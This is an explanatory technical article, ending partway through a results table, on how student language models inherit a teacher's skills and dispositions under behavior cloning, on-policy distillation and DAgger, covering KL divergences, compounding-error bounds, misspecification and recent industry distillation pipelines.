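# On-Policy and Offline Imitation from Imperfect Teachers: Which Values a Student Model Inherits

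## Teachers, students and the ways to copy behavior

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which one system, the student, learns to act by copying another, the teacher. Roboticists have used it for decades. Researchers who work on language models usually call it knowledge distillation. Developers usually distill to cut costs, training a small model to behave like a large one that is expensive to run. They also do it to merge several specialist models into one, or to restore skills that a model lost during later training.

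A student model copies its teacher's conduct as well as its skills. A small model that learns how its teacher solves equations can also learn how the teacher responds to someone who wants help with a crime, and whether the teacher admits not knowing something. Teachers are rarely perfect. They make random mistakes, have bad tendencies, misjudge unfamiliar situations, or act on information the student will never have. Whether the student ends up with each of these flaws or with the behavior its developer wanted may depend on how the copying works. In *offline imitation*, the student learns from a fixed set of examples the teacher produced. In *on-policy imitation*, the student acts first, and the teacher then supplies answers or scores for the situations the student has reached.

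### States, trajectories and the horizon

Suppose the teacher is an assistant with two habits that its developer wants to keep. It refuses requests for help with serious harm, and it says so when it is unsure of a fact. Formally, the assistant is a *policy*, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. For a language model, an action is one token (a word or a piece of a word), and the *state* is the prompt plus everything the model has written or observed since.

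Suppose a user asks how to forge a prescription. That request is the first state, and the teacher might assign a probability of 0.6 to opening with "I", 0.3 to "Sorry" and 0.001 to "Sure". If it draws "I", the next state is the request plus "I", and the policy gives new probabilities for the second token. The sequence of states and actions, from the request to the last token of the reply, is a *trajectory*. The number of steps is the *horizon*, H, so a 200-token answer has a horizon of 200. For agents, which call tools and read the results over many rounds, researchers often count each turn as one step, and the state then includes whatever the tools returned.

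Copying a policy is difficult because a policy's actions affect which states it reaches next. The teacher almost never opens a reply to the forger with "Sure", so a collection of its replies contains almost no examples of what to do after "Sure". A student that is still learning will sometimes write it and reach a state that its training examples barely cover, where a second error is more likely than the first was. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives this as the main reason for having the teacher guide the student on text the student wrote, because a fixed answer offers no direct guidance at points it never passes through.

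### Four methods and three choices

Four methods account for most of the work on this subject. They differ in the source of the states, the source of the label or score at each state, and the loss that training minimizes (a loss is a number that falls as the student gets closer to its target). In the formulas, $\pi_T$ is the teacher's policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the student's, where $\theta$ is the student's adjustable parameters. The distribution of states reached when policy $\pi$ acts is $d_\pi$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average.

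*Behavior cloning* is supervised training on the teacher's recorded actions. The teacher writes complete replies, and at every position the student has to predict the token that the teacher wrote next:

$$L_{\text{BC}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_T},\;a\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on teacher text penalizes a student for giving the teacher's tokens low probability. The loss is 0.69 for a token the student gave a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 for one it gave 0.01. SFT requires only the text, so it works even with a commercial model whose internals are hidden.

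*Off-policy distillation* keeps the teacher's states and changes the label. The student now sees the teacher's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, and learns to match them:

$$L_{\text{off}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_T}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between two probability distributions and is zero when they agree. Both offline methods have the same target, because the cloning loss, averaged over the teacher's possible tokens, equals this divergence plus a constant that the student cannot affect. They differ in how much one example reveals. If the teacher has a 30 percent chance of giving in to a borderline request, a single recorded reply shows only whether it gave in or refused that time, while the teacher's probabilities show the 30 percent chance.

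*On-policy distillation* leaves the writing to the student. The teacher runs once over the student's text and returns the probabilities that it would have given at each position. The most common loss is the divergence taken the other way round:

$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\pi_\theta}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\Vert\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big]$$

Many implementations estimate this from the one token the student sampled, using the score $\log\pi_T(a\mid s)-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$. A positive score raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it. For example, if the student starts its reply to the forger with "Sure", which has a probability of 0.05 under the student and 0.001 under the teacher, the score is about −3.9, so training makes "Sure" less likely.

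*DAgger*, short for dataset aggregation, also goes to the student's states, but there it collects an action from the teacher. The student, or a mixture of student and teacher, produces the trajectory. At each state along it the teacher supplies what it would have done, and those answers join a growing dataset on which the student retrains:

$$L_{\text{DAgger}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\mu},\;a\sim\pi_T(\cdot\mid s)}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big],\qquad \mu=\beta\,\pi_T+(1-\beta)\,\pi_\theta$$

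Here $\beta$ is the teacher's share of control, which shrinks toward zero over the rounds. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) use the method to train software-engineering agents. They consider it better than on-policy distillation in one respect, which is that it can use the teacher's written output without access to its probabilities.

| Method | Who produces the states | Who supplies the label or score | Loss at each state |
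|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning (SFT on teacher text) | Teacher | Teacher, through the action it took | $-\log\pi_\theta(a_T\mid s)$ |
| Off-policy distillation | Teacher | Teacher, through its full probabilities | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T\Vert\pi_\theta)$ |
| On-policy distillation | Student | Teacher, through its probabilities for the student's text | Usually $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi_T)$ |
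| DAgger | Student, or a student–teacher mixture | Teacher, through the action it would take | $-\log\pi_\theta(a_T\mid s)$ |

On-policy distillation and DAgger are similar, but they differ in how a flawed teacher's errors reach the student. If the student reaches a state where the teacher has a 30 percent chance of acting wrongly, DAgger samples an action from the teacher, so the wrong action enters the dataset as the correct answer about 30 percent of the time. On-policy distillation from sampled tokens uses only the probability that the teacher assigns to the student's own action. If the student rarely takes the wrong action, the teacher's tendency toward it rarely affects training. How much this protects the student depends on the divergence used.

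### Forward and reverse KL

For two distributions P and Q over the same actions, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,Q)=\sum_a P(a)\,\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

KL divergence weights each disagreement between teacher and student by its probability under P. P is the teacher in *forward KL* and the student in *reverse KL*.

Reduce the assistant's behavior at one state to two options, giving in to a harmful request or refusing it. The teacher shows the flaw with probability 0.3 and the student with probability 0.001. With natural logarithms, whose unit is the nat:

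$$\text{forward}=0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.001}+0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.999}\approx 1.71-0.25=1.46$$

$$\text{reverse}=0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.3}+0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.7}\approx -0.01+0.36=0.35$$

Forward KL is large when the student lacks the teacher's flaw. Reverse KL is about a quarter as large, and nearly all of it comes from the student giving refusal a higher probability than the teacher does.

Training follows the slope of a loss, and the slopes of forward and reverse KL differ more than their values do. Let $p$ be the teacher's probability of the flaw and $q$ the student's. The student's logit for the flaw is the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The slope of forward KL with respect to that logit is $q-p$, or −0.299. For reverse KL it is $q(1-q)\big[\ln\frac{q}{p}-\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\big]$, or about −0.006, so the push toward the flaw is about fifty times weaker. When training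 scores only the tokens that the student draws, about 94 percent of this push comes from draws of the flaw, which happen once in a thousand. After a thousand passes through the state, a student would still have a 37 percent chance of never having produced the flaw. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) states the general rule that reverse KL penalizes tokens the teacher finds unlikely but does not account for the teacher's options that the student does not visit.

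This gives some reason to expect that on-policy distillation will not pass on all of a teacher's bad behavior. But both divergences reach zero only where the student matches the teacher exactly, at 0.3, so a flexible enough student trained for long enough will acquire the flaw under either one. *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) adds that this equivalence assumes ample capacity and perfect optimization, which real students rarely have. Any protection therefore depends on slow learning and luck, and does not last.

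The same arithmetic applies when the rare behavior is good. If the teacher admits uncertainty with probability 0.3 and the student with probability 0.001, reverse KL is just as slow to teach this habit as it is to teach the flaw. This is one reason developers usually begin with a round of SFT. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains that SFT makes new tokens available to the student, and reverse KL then selects among what the student can already produce. SFT may also make the teacher's flaws available to the student.

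If the example is reversed, with the flaw at 0.3 in the student and 0.001 in the teacher, the figures swap, and reverse KL is 1.46 nats and forward KL 0.35. Reverse KL is good at removing what the student does and the teacher would not, including improvements. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a small mathematics model that reinforcement learning had improved and distilled it on-policy from its own earlier, weaker checkpoint. The student fell back almost exactly to its old level. Distillation from a larger teacher that scored slightly higher than the student lowered it to the same level. These were tests of mathematical reasoning, and refusals might behave differently, but they show that a student can lose its own good behavior when it is distilled from a teacher that lacks it.

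Another difference appears when the student is too small to match the teacher. *MiniLLM* (Gu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it by fitting a single bell curve to a teacher distribution with several humps. Forward KL produces a wide curve that covers the humps and the gaps between them, where the teacher puts almost no probability. Reverse KL produces a curve concentrated on one major hump. Researchers call the first behavior mode-covering and the second mode-seeking. For the assistant, mode-seeking would tend to keep the refusal that the teacher gives 70 percent of the time and drop the lapse it shows 30 percent of the time, but it would tend to keep the lapse if those percentages were reversed.

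None of this follows from training being on-policy, because the divergence is a separate choice. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-policy Distillation of Language Models*, treat the source of the text and the divergence as two settings, and their basic on-policy loss uses forward KL. Some recent systems also apply forward KL to student-written text. *Micius-Flash* (2026), for example, describes an engineering model trained with forward KL over the teacher's 32 most probable tokens, with all other tokens pooled into one category. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), a comparison on student-written answers to science questions, forward KL gave higher scores at most checkpoints and kept the student's choices more varied throughout. A flawed token with a teacher probability of 0.3 would be among the top 32, so the full slope of 0.299 would apply each time the student reached that state.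 To interpret a report that on-policy training did or did not pass on a flaw, readers therefore need to know which divergence the experimenters used.

### Values and dispositions

Researchers who study copying infer a model's *dispositions* from what it does in many situations. A disposition is a stable tendency to choose one way when considerations conflict, and "value" is shorthand for it. For example, a request for a forged prescription sets being helpful against avoiding harm, and a question about an obscure date sets giving a satisfying answer against being honest. If the teacher resolves such conflicts one way across many prompts and the student then does too, researchers say that the student has inherited the disposition. Typical measures are the refusal rate, the attack success rate (the share of harmful requests with which a model complies) and the share of unanswerable questions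 on which the model says that it does not know.

Refusal rates depend on the rule for classifying replies, which can be strict. *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) used a language model as the judge in its refusal experiments and instructed it to count a reply as a refusal only if it explicitly declines. Vague, evasive or useless replies count as answers, as do referrals to other sources. The judge reads only the final reply, not the reasoning before it. A student that had learned its teacher's caution only as evasiveness would therefore be classified as compliant, but might be classified as safe under a looser rule. Refusal rates from two papers can be compared only if the papers use comparable rules.

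A matching rate also doesn't show why the student behaves as it does. The student may have learned to decline whenever "forge" appears in the prompt, which would look like the teacher's disposition until a user phrased the request differently. Tests on requests unlike the training prompts can catch some of this. Honesty is harder to test. Thinking Machines Lab repeats an earlier finding that students trained on teacher-written text can pick up the teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy. The teacher writes "I'm not sure" where its own knowledge has gaps. The student has different gaps, so if it only learns to repeat the phrase where the teacher used it, it may still bluff about things it doesn't know.

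### On-policy distillation from 2023 to the released models

Agarwal and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, proposed Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD) in June 2023. Their teacher model had about 3 billion parameters, and their students had between 77 million and 800 million. The students summarized news articles, translated text and solved arithmetic problems, and GKD trained them on their own outputs, using the teacher's probabilities as feedback. Averaged over the student sizes, GKD's gain over the starting student was 2.1 times that of older distillation methods on summarization, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. The best divergence, or measure of the difference between the student's and teacher's probabilities, varied with the task.

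MiniLLM appeared the same month. Gu and colleagues applied reverse KL to the whole reply, so each token's score also depends on the tokens that follow it. Small students drifted into degenerate text, such as repeated phrases, that the teacher scored highly, so the researchers drew each token from a blend of the two models, with a weight of 20 percent on the teacher. Summing the scores also favored short replies, even empty ones, so they averaged the scores over the length of the reply.

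A low reverse KL can still accompany bad behavior. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always corresponds to behavior that is probable under the teacher. But the teacher's probabilities at each step depend on the text so far, and after a phrase has appeared several times in a row, another repetition is probably the most likely continuation. The lab's post includes a milder example, in which a student answered a trick question about ice cubes in a hot frying pan as if it were plain arithmetic. The tokens that began the misguided steps were penalized, but the wrong final answer was not, because it followed predictably from the preceding text. If the teacher itself is flawed, the behavior that is probable under it also includes the flaw.

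Alibaba's Qwen team brought on-policy distillation to a major model family in May 2025. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained its six smaller models first on replies written by larger teachers, then on the students' own replies, using probabilities from one of two larger Qwen3 models. The team also compared on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries tasks and receives a reward for success. Both runs began from the same student of 8 billion parameters, which scored 55.0 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. RL raised the score to 67.6 in 17,920 hours of GPU time, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4 in 1,800 hours.

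Thinking Machines Lab's post of October 2025 reduced the method to a recipe of four steps:

1. Connect to the teacher model.
2. Sample replies from the student.
3. Obtain the teacher's log-probability for each token and subtract it from the student's, which gives an estimate of the reverse KL at that token.
4. Pass the negative of that number, as a reward, to an ordinary RL program.

Software that already keeps a model close to a reference model can be adapted for on-policy distillation by changing a single line. In the company's own test, SFT on 400,000 prompts had brought a Qwen3 student to 60 percent on the same competition, and 150 steps of on-policy distillation on about 77,000 prompts then raised it to 70 percent. By extrapolation, SFT alone would have needed about 2 million prompts to reach that score. It would have taken nine times as much computation as distillation if the teacher's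 text already existed, and about thirty times as much if the text had to be generated.

Much of on-policy distillation's advantage over RL comes from denser feedback. An RL reward arrives once per attempt, so a student learns that its answer was wrong but not which step went wrong. The post compares this to playing chess without a coach and hearing only who won, and compares a teacher's scores to a grade on every move. Distillation also takes less computation, because the small model writes the reply, the large one scores it in a single pass, and scoring can begin before the reply is complete. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, describes another saving. Its RL stage for reasoning sampled 32 replies to each prompt, because a reply earned credit only by comparison with the others, while one reply was enough in the distillation stage. These comparisons leave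 out the cost of training the teacher.

By 2026 developers were using the method on their main models as well as their small ones. GLM-5's last training stage used it to recover skills that successive rounds of RL had weakened, with the model's own earlier checkpoints as teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describe training separate specialists and then distilling them into one model with reverse KL. Solar Open 2 has twelve such teachers. The teachers in these pipelines are often closely related to the student, which can help keep training stable. In experiments for *MOPD* (2026), a stronger outside model replaced a mathematics teacher that shared the student's origin. Training became unstable, and one version collapsed around step 18.

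Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash is the case that bears most directly on inherited values. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes using RL to train specialist teachers in areas such as search, coding, mathematics and safety alignment. During distillation, each prompt went to the teacher for its area. The student slightly exceeded its best teacher on the AIME 2025 competition (94.1 to 93.9) but fell short on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web (45.4 to 51.7). The table comparing the student with its best teachers has twelve rows, covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, writing and tool use. None covers safety, so the table doesn't show how much of the safety teacher's disposition the student inherited.

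## Why small copying errors can grow, and when they do not

The argument for training a student on its own states is older than language models. Roboticists worked it out around 2010, with racing and platform games as test cases, and it has four premises:

1. The student sometimes acts differently from the teacher, even in situations like those in its training data.
2. A wrong action can lead to states that the teacher's data do not contain, and the student errs more often there.
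3. The teacher is available for questions about those states, and its answers are good.
4. A student that agrees with the teacher in those states behaves as its developer wanted.

Offline imitation has a problem if errors lead the student to unfamiliar states. On-policy imitation may solve it, depending on the teacher. Most of the theory takes the teacher's quality for granted, because the theorems measure how far the student falls short of the teacher, so a student that exactly copied a teacher with a bad disposition would have an error of zero.

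### The quadratic bound

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the cost of copying errors can grow with the square of the horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. Suppose the teacher always takes the same action in a given state, and each step costs between 0 (best) and 1 (worst). Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost when policy $\pi$ acts for H steps. The student's error rate, $\varepsilon$, is the average share of steps in the teacher's trajectories on which the student would act differently from the teacher.

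Imagine the student and the teacher starting from the same state, with the same chance events affecting both. Until they first disagree, they pass through identical states. The chance that the first disagreement comes at step t is therefore at most $e_t$, the student's error rate at step t of the teacher's trajectories. From there, assume the worst, which is a cost of 1 at each of the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. Adding up the possibilities gives

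$$J(\pi_\theta)-J(\pi_T)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{H}e_t\,(H-t+1)\;\le\;H\sum_{t=1}^{H}e_t\;=\;H^2\varepsilon$$

The bound contains $H^2$ because the student can make a mistake at any of the $H$ steps, and each mistake can affect all the steps that follow. The bound is tight. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example in which the student's cost is $(1-\varepsilon H)J(\pi_T)+H^2\varepsilon$. This is the cost of a student that goes wrong with probability $\varepsilon H$ and then incurs the maximum cost at every step.

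For a less extreme case, take an agent that works for 100 steps and has a 1 percent chance of slipping at each. If nothing can undo a slip, step t is good only if the agent has not slipped by then, which has a probability of $0.99^t$. The expected number of bad steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\big(1-0.99^t\big)=100-99\,\big(1-0.99^{100}\big)\approx 37$$

If the agent recovers immediately, each slip spoils one step, and the expected number of spoiled steps is 1. The figures below are for other error rates and episode lengths.

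| Error rate per step | Steps | Bad steps if a slip is permanent | Bad steps if the agent recovers at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1% | 200 | 114 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 4.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 200 | 18.8 | 0.2 |

Doubling the episode length nearly quadruples the damage at the lower error rate, as the quadratic bound suggests, but only triples it at the higher rate, because most episodes have already gone wrong.

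Text generation has the same structure. Ross and colleagues cite Kääriäinen's example of a sequence-prediction model that has a fixed error rate when it reads the correct previous output. By their formula, a model with a 1 percent error rate makes about 29 mistakes in 100 steps when it reads its own outputs instead.

Two video game experiments show what kinds of states a teacher's demonstrations can leave out. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a simple linear controller learned to steer from laps that a human had driven with a joystick. More laps did not help the controller, because nearly all of them were alike and none showed how to get back to the middle of the track. In Super Mario Bros., the teacher was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance away. The student trained to copy it often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the planner was never in.

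### DAgger and recoverability

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger to limit the growth of copying errors. In the first round, the teacher chooses all the actions. In each later round, a mixture of the student and teacher chooses them, the teacher labels every state visited with the action it would take, and the developer trains a new student on all the data so far. After the last round, the developer keeps the student that performs best in validation.

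At each step of round $i$, the teacher acts with probability $\beta_i$. The usual schedule is $\beta_i=p^{\,i-1}$, which starts at 1 and shrinks by a constant factor $p$ each round. In the simplest version, the teacher acts only in the first round, and Ross and colleagues found that this often works best. Some help from the teacher is useful early, when a poor student would otherwise fill the dataset with states that later students never visit, but too much help slows learning. In the Mario experiment, training converged more slowly with $p=0.9$ than with $p=0.5$.

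The theory requires the average of $\beta_i$, the teacher's share of the mixture, to approach zero, because the student will eventually act alone. In an episode of H steps, the states the mixture visits differ from the student's own by at most $2H\beta_i$, on a scale where 2 means no overlap. For an episode of 100 steps, this bound is informative only when $\beta_i$ is below 1 percent.

Keeping the old data also matters, because each new student visits different states. Each round is therefore a new learning problem, and a student trained only on the latest batch could forget how to handle earlier states. Training on all the data so far is a known strategy in online learning. If the loss is strongly convex (shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point), the students' average loss over many rounds approaches $\varepsilon_N$, the loss of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one student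 must then do about that well on the states it reaches itself. Neural network losses are not convex in the network's parameters, so this part of the argument suggests a similar result for language models but does not prove it.

What a low error rate on the student's own states is worth depends on *recoverability*. Let u be the largest amount that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over right afterwards. Now suppose the student acts for the first t steps of an episode and the teacher finishes it. Moving the handover one step later changes the cost only if the two disagree at that step, and then by at most u. After H such moves the student controls the entire episode, so

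$$J(\pi_\theta)\;\le\;J(\pi_T)+u\,H\,\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{own}}$ is the student's error rate on its own states. For DAgger, Ross and colleagues derive a bound of $uH\varepsilon_N$ plus a constant, after a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uH$.

With an error rate of 1 percent over 100 steps, the extra cost is at most 1 if the teacher could repair any slip at once, and at most 5 if a slip takes five steps to repair. If a slip ruins the whole episode, u is 100 and the bound is 100, the same as for behavior cloning. DAgger does not help with a mistake that even the teacher could not have repaired. If an agent deletes the only copy of a user's file, for example, training on the states that follow can teach it what the teacher would do next, such as telling the user what happened. That is worth learning, but it does not bring back the file, so the only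 protection is to make the deletion rarer.

In the kart experiment, the teacher could always steer back to the middle. Each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. After 5 rounds the DAgger student almost never fell off the track, and after 15 it never did. In the Mario game, the student learned to get unstuck once later rounds included examples of what the planner would do when Mario was next to an obstacle.

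Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, doubt that these conditions hold widely. A small u means that no single wrong action does much damage, which is often untrue where the stakes are high. They also question the labels, because a human who names the right action without being in control gets no feedback from the system and is likely to give worse answers. Their alternative gives the teacher control whenever the student's intended action would cause a loss greater than a threshold p. The resulting bound is $pH+f\varepsilon H^2$, where f is the share of steps on which the teacher steps in. If p is zero, the teacher controls everything and the method becomes behavior cloning. If p is well chosen and large losses are rare enough, f becomes small enough that the bound grows almost linearly with the horizon. Unlike DAgger, this method requires the teacher to know how much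 damage an action would do.

### Why cloning may not compound errors after all

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the quadratic bound does not imply that offline imitation is inherently worse over long episodes. Researchers had commonly drawn that conclusion for more than a decade. The bound takes the error rate per step as given, whereas Foster et al. studied how low that rate gets when a student trains on n complete trajectories with the log loss, the loss used in SFT.

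Suppose the teacher is deterministic and is itself one of $|\Pi|$ candidate policies that the student could learn. Suppose also that the total reward for an episode lies between 0 and R. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{reward lost relative to the teacher}\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 trajectories and 95 percent confidence, the student loses at most about 8.5 percent of R, regardless of the horizon H. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R equals H and this limit grows linearly with the horizon, as DAgger's does when mistakes can be repaired with little loss of reward.

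The proof uses whole trajectories instead of single steps. Let $\rho$ be the chance that student and teacher disagree at least once during an episode. Until they disagree, they pass through the same states, so $\rho$ is the same whichever of them is in control. The teacher's trajectories are therefore enough to estimate how often the student will leave the teacher's path when it acts alone. The student loses reward relative to the teacher only in episodes with a disagreement, and then at most R, so the expected loss is at most $R\rho$. Minimizing the log loss selects the candidate policy that makes the recorded trajectories most probable, and standard results on such estimates limit $\rho$ to about $8\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$.

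This is compatible with the figure of 37 bad steps in 100 for a student that slips on 1 percent of steps and cannot recover. But such a student would depart from the teacher's recorded actions in 63 percent of 100-step trajectories, so a handful of trajectories would be enough to rule it out in favor of a candidate that never slips. Longer trajectories expose smaller error rates, so the error rate that can remain after training shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/H, which cancels one of the two factors of H in the older bound.

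Interaction can't improve on this in the worst case. Foster and colleagues constructed a problem with two states, two actions and two candidate policies. Every learner, offline or interactive, loses at least a constant times H/n on some version of it, even though the teacher could recover from any mistake with a loss of 1.

They also trained students on episodes of 50 to 500 steps in a simulated walking task and the Atari game Beamrider. The students' shortfall did not grow with the horizon in either task, and it shrank slightly in Beamrider. In a third task, where a small transformer had to close a series of open brackets in the right order, longer sequences did produce larger losses. The researchers think this is because tracking more brackets takes a more complex policy, which is harder to learn. Consistent with this, a measure of the size of the teacher network's weights rose with sequence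 length. A longer horizon can therefore still affect the result by making the task harder, even when the horizon does not appear in the formula.

### The assumptions behind the result

The student has to use the same parameters at every step, as transformers do. If it learned a separate policy for each step, $\ln|\Pi|$ would grow with H, and the quadratic dependence would return when there are rewards at every step. In that setting, DAgger does better than cloning when errors are easy to correct. This exception matters little for language models, since almost all students used in practice share parameters across steps.

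Language models usually sample their replies, so a deterministic teacher is a less realistic assumption. For a random teacher, the bound gains a term proportional to $\sqrt{\sigma^2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n}$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the total reward depends on the teacher's random choices. $\sigma^2$ is large if the teacher sometimes gives in to a harmful request and that choice determines how the whole conversation goes. In the worst case, with rewards at every step, the student needs on the order of $H^2$ trajectories. Interactive learners need as many, so this result does not favor on-policy training. The target in all these results is the teacher's actual behavior, including its lapses. Separate theorems cover students that outperform a teacher who errs at random.

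Training must also come close to the lowest possible loss. With the log loss, an excess of $\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ per trajectory adds only about $R\,\varepsilon_{\text{opt}}$ to the bound. But that excess is a sum over all the steps in a trajectory. If a network's loss is above the minimum by a fixed amount on every token, the excess grows with the length of the reply, and the bound depends on the horizon again.

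Even when all the assumptions hold, interaction can help for reasons unrelated to length. Foster and colleagues describe a two-step episode in which the teacher's first action follows a complicated random pattern, and a simple rule at the second step repairs a wrong first action. A clone needs many trajectories to learn the pattern, while a DAgger student can get the first action wrong and learn the repair in a few episodes. In another of their examples, the teacher never visits a state where its action would reveal which of two policies it follows. A learner that deliberately went there would identify the policy almost immediately. Cloning cannot do this, and neither can standard DAgger, because it does not seek out informative states. The researchers call these constructions "somewhat contrived", but they show that two approaches with equal worst-case performance can differ greatly on particular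 problems.

### When the student cannot represent the teacher

The assumption most likely to fail in practice is that the teacher is among the policies the student could learn. A small student may have no parameter setting that reproduces a large teacher. Theorists call this *misspecification*. If even the best available student disagrees with the teacher on a share $\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}$ of steps, Foster and colleagues report that cloning by counting errors has the bound

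$$\text{reward lost}\;\lesssim\;RH\left(\frac{\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}+\varepsilon_{\text{apx}}\right)$$

where $\lesssim$ ignores constant factors. This bound is tight in general. More data shrinks the first term and leaves the second alone. With R and H both at 100 and an unavoidable error rate of 1 percent, the second term is 100, which is the entire reward.

The log loss can still give a bound without H, but only if some available student closely matches the teacher's distribution over whole trajectories. This condition is harder to meet in longer episodes because small mismatches at each step add up. Foster and colleagues leave open how much interaction helps in the misspecified case.

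Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, argue that it is essential. They distinguish misspecification from errors caused by imperfect training or too few examples, which more computation or data can reduce. A misspecified student cannot avoid some mistakes, so it must learn which ones have serious consequences. For example, a small assistant might be unable to tell a pharmacist's question about prescription forms from a forger's. It will then either refuse some pharmacists or help some forgers, and a count of disagreements with the teacher weights the two errors equally.

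DAgger trains the student in the states that its own mistakes lead to, but the teacher's answers there do not show how bad each mistake is. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, noted that methods of this kind neither need nor benefit from information about how bad each action is. Their extension, AggreVaTe, uses that information. Foster and colleagues prove that, in another two-step problem, such feedback can reduce the data needed by an arbitrarily large amount, but only for an interactive learner. Adding the same feedback to the states in a fixed set of teacher trajectories does not help.

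Espinosa-Dice and colleagues instead use inverse reinforcement learning, in which the learner infers a reward that separates the teacher's behavior from the student's, then trains the student by trial and error to earn that reward. Earlier methods saved time by starting these trials from states in the teacher's demonstrations, but a misspecified student may be unable to reach those states on its own. A humanoid robot, for example, might learn to finish a backflip from the halfway point but never be able to get there. In other cases the student can copy the next action but not what comes after it, as when a robot arm brings a peg to a hole but lacks the sense of touch to insert it. They prove that starting some trials from states that a good policy within the student's abilities would visit helps, and they found the same in simulated control and locomotion tasks. In practice, those states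 might come from recorded attempts by less skilled performers. The goal is still to match the best teacher's performance, but that teacher's trajectories are then not the best place to train.

They also show how much of the difficulty comes from not knowing where actions lead. If the learner already knows which states each policy would reach, it can select a good student from N recorded examples without interaction. The student's shortfall is at most

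$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma}\,\min_{\pi\in\Pi}\lVert d^{\pi}-d^{\pi_T}\rVert_1$$

plus a sampling error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ plays the part of the horizon, and the minimum is the gap between what the teacher does and what the most similar available student does. For a model that writes a single reply, this kind of knowledge is cheap, because each new token simply joins the text. An agent can't know in advance what a tool or a user will send back.

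A copied policy can also fail because it lacks the memory its demonstrator used, as Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*. Human demonstrators act on what they remember, while many robot policies receive only the last one or two camera frames. Robots often do better when they carry out a long series of planned actions before looking again, usually explained as leaving fewer decisions in which errors can compound. Zeng and colleagues trained the same kind of policy on demonstrations from experts that relied on memory and experts that did not. When the expert did not rely on memory, the advantage of acting without looking mostly disappeared. On a furniture-assembly task, measures against compounding errors, including a variant of DAgger, made much less difference. Giving the robot a long enough history also removed the advantage. A developer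 who sees a cloned agent drift might therefore check what information the teacher had before turning to on-policy training.

### A comparison on software agents

The DAgger experiment by Li and colleagues is the most direct recent test of these ideas on language models. It used software agents, which are useful for this test because an agent that starts by editing the wrong file can spend the rest of the episode on it. The students were two Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialized in coding. All three used the same interface and could take up to 100 actions per task. The students trained on 2,338 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real bug reports with automated tests. The researchers evaluated them on another 100 SWE-Gym tasks and on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a similar benchmark.

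The study compared SFT and on-policy distillation (with reverse KL) against two methods that mixed student and teacher turns. In the DAgger-style method, either the student or the teacher, picked at random, took each turn. In a variant with sampling taken from AggreVaTe, the student worked alone for up to 40 turns, and then the teacher finished the task. The study also included GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that used the test results as its reward, on a separate set of 293 tasks.

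The table gives the share of tasks that each student resolved.

| Training | 4B, SWE-Gym | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, SWE-Gym | 8B, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 11.2% | 2.0% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 8.0% | 11.6% | 4.0% | 8.2% |
| SFT | 15.0% | 22.9% | 12.0% | 23.4% |
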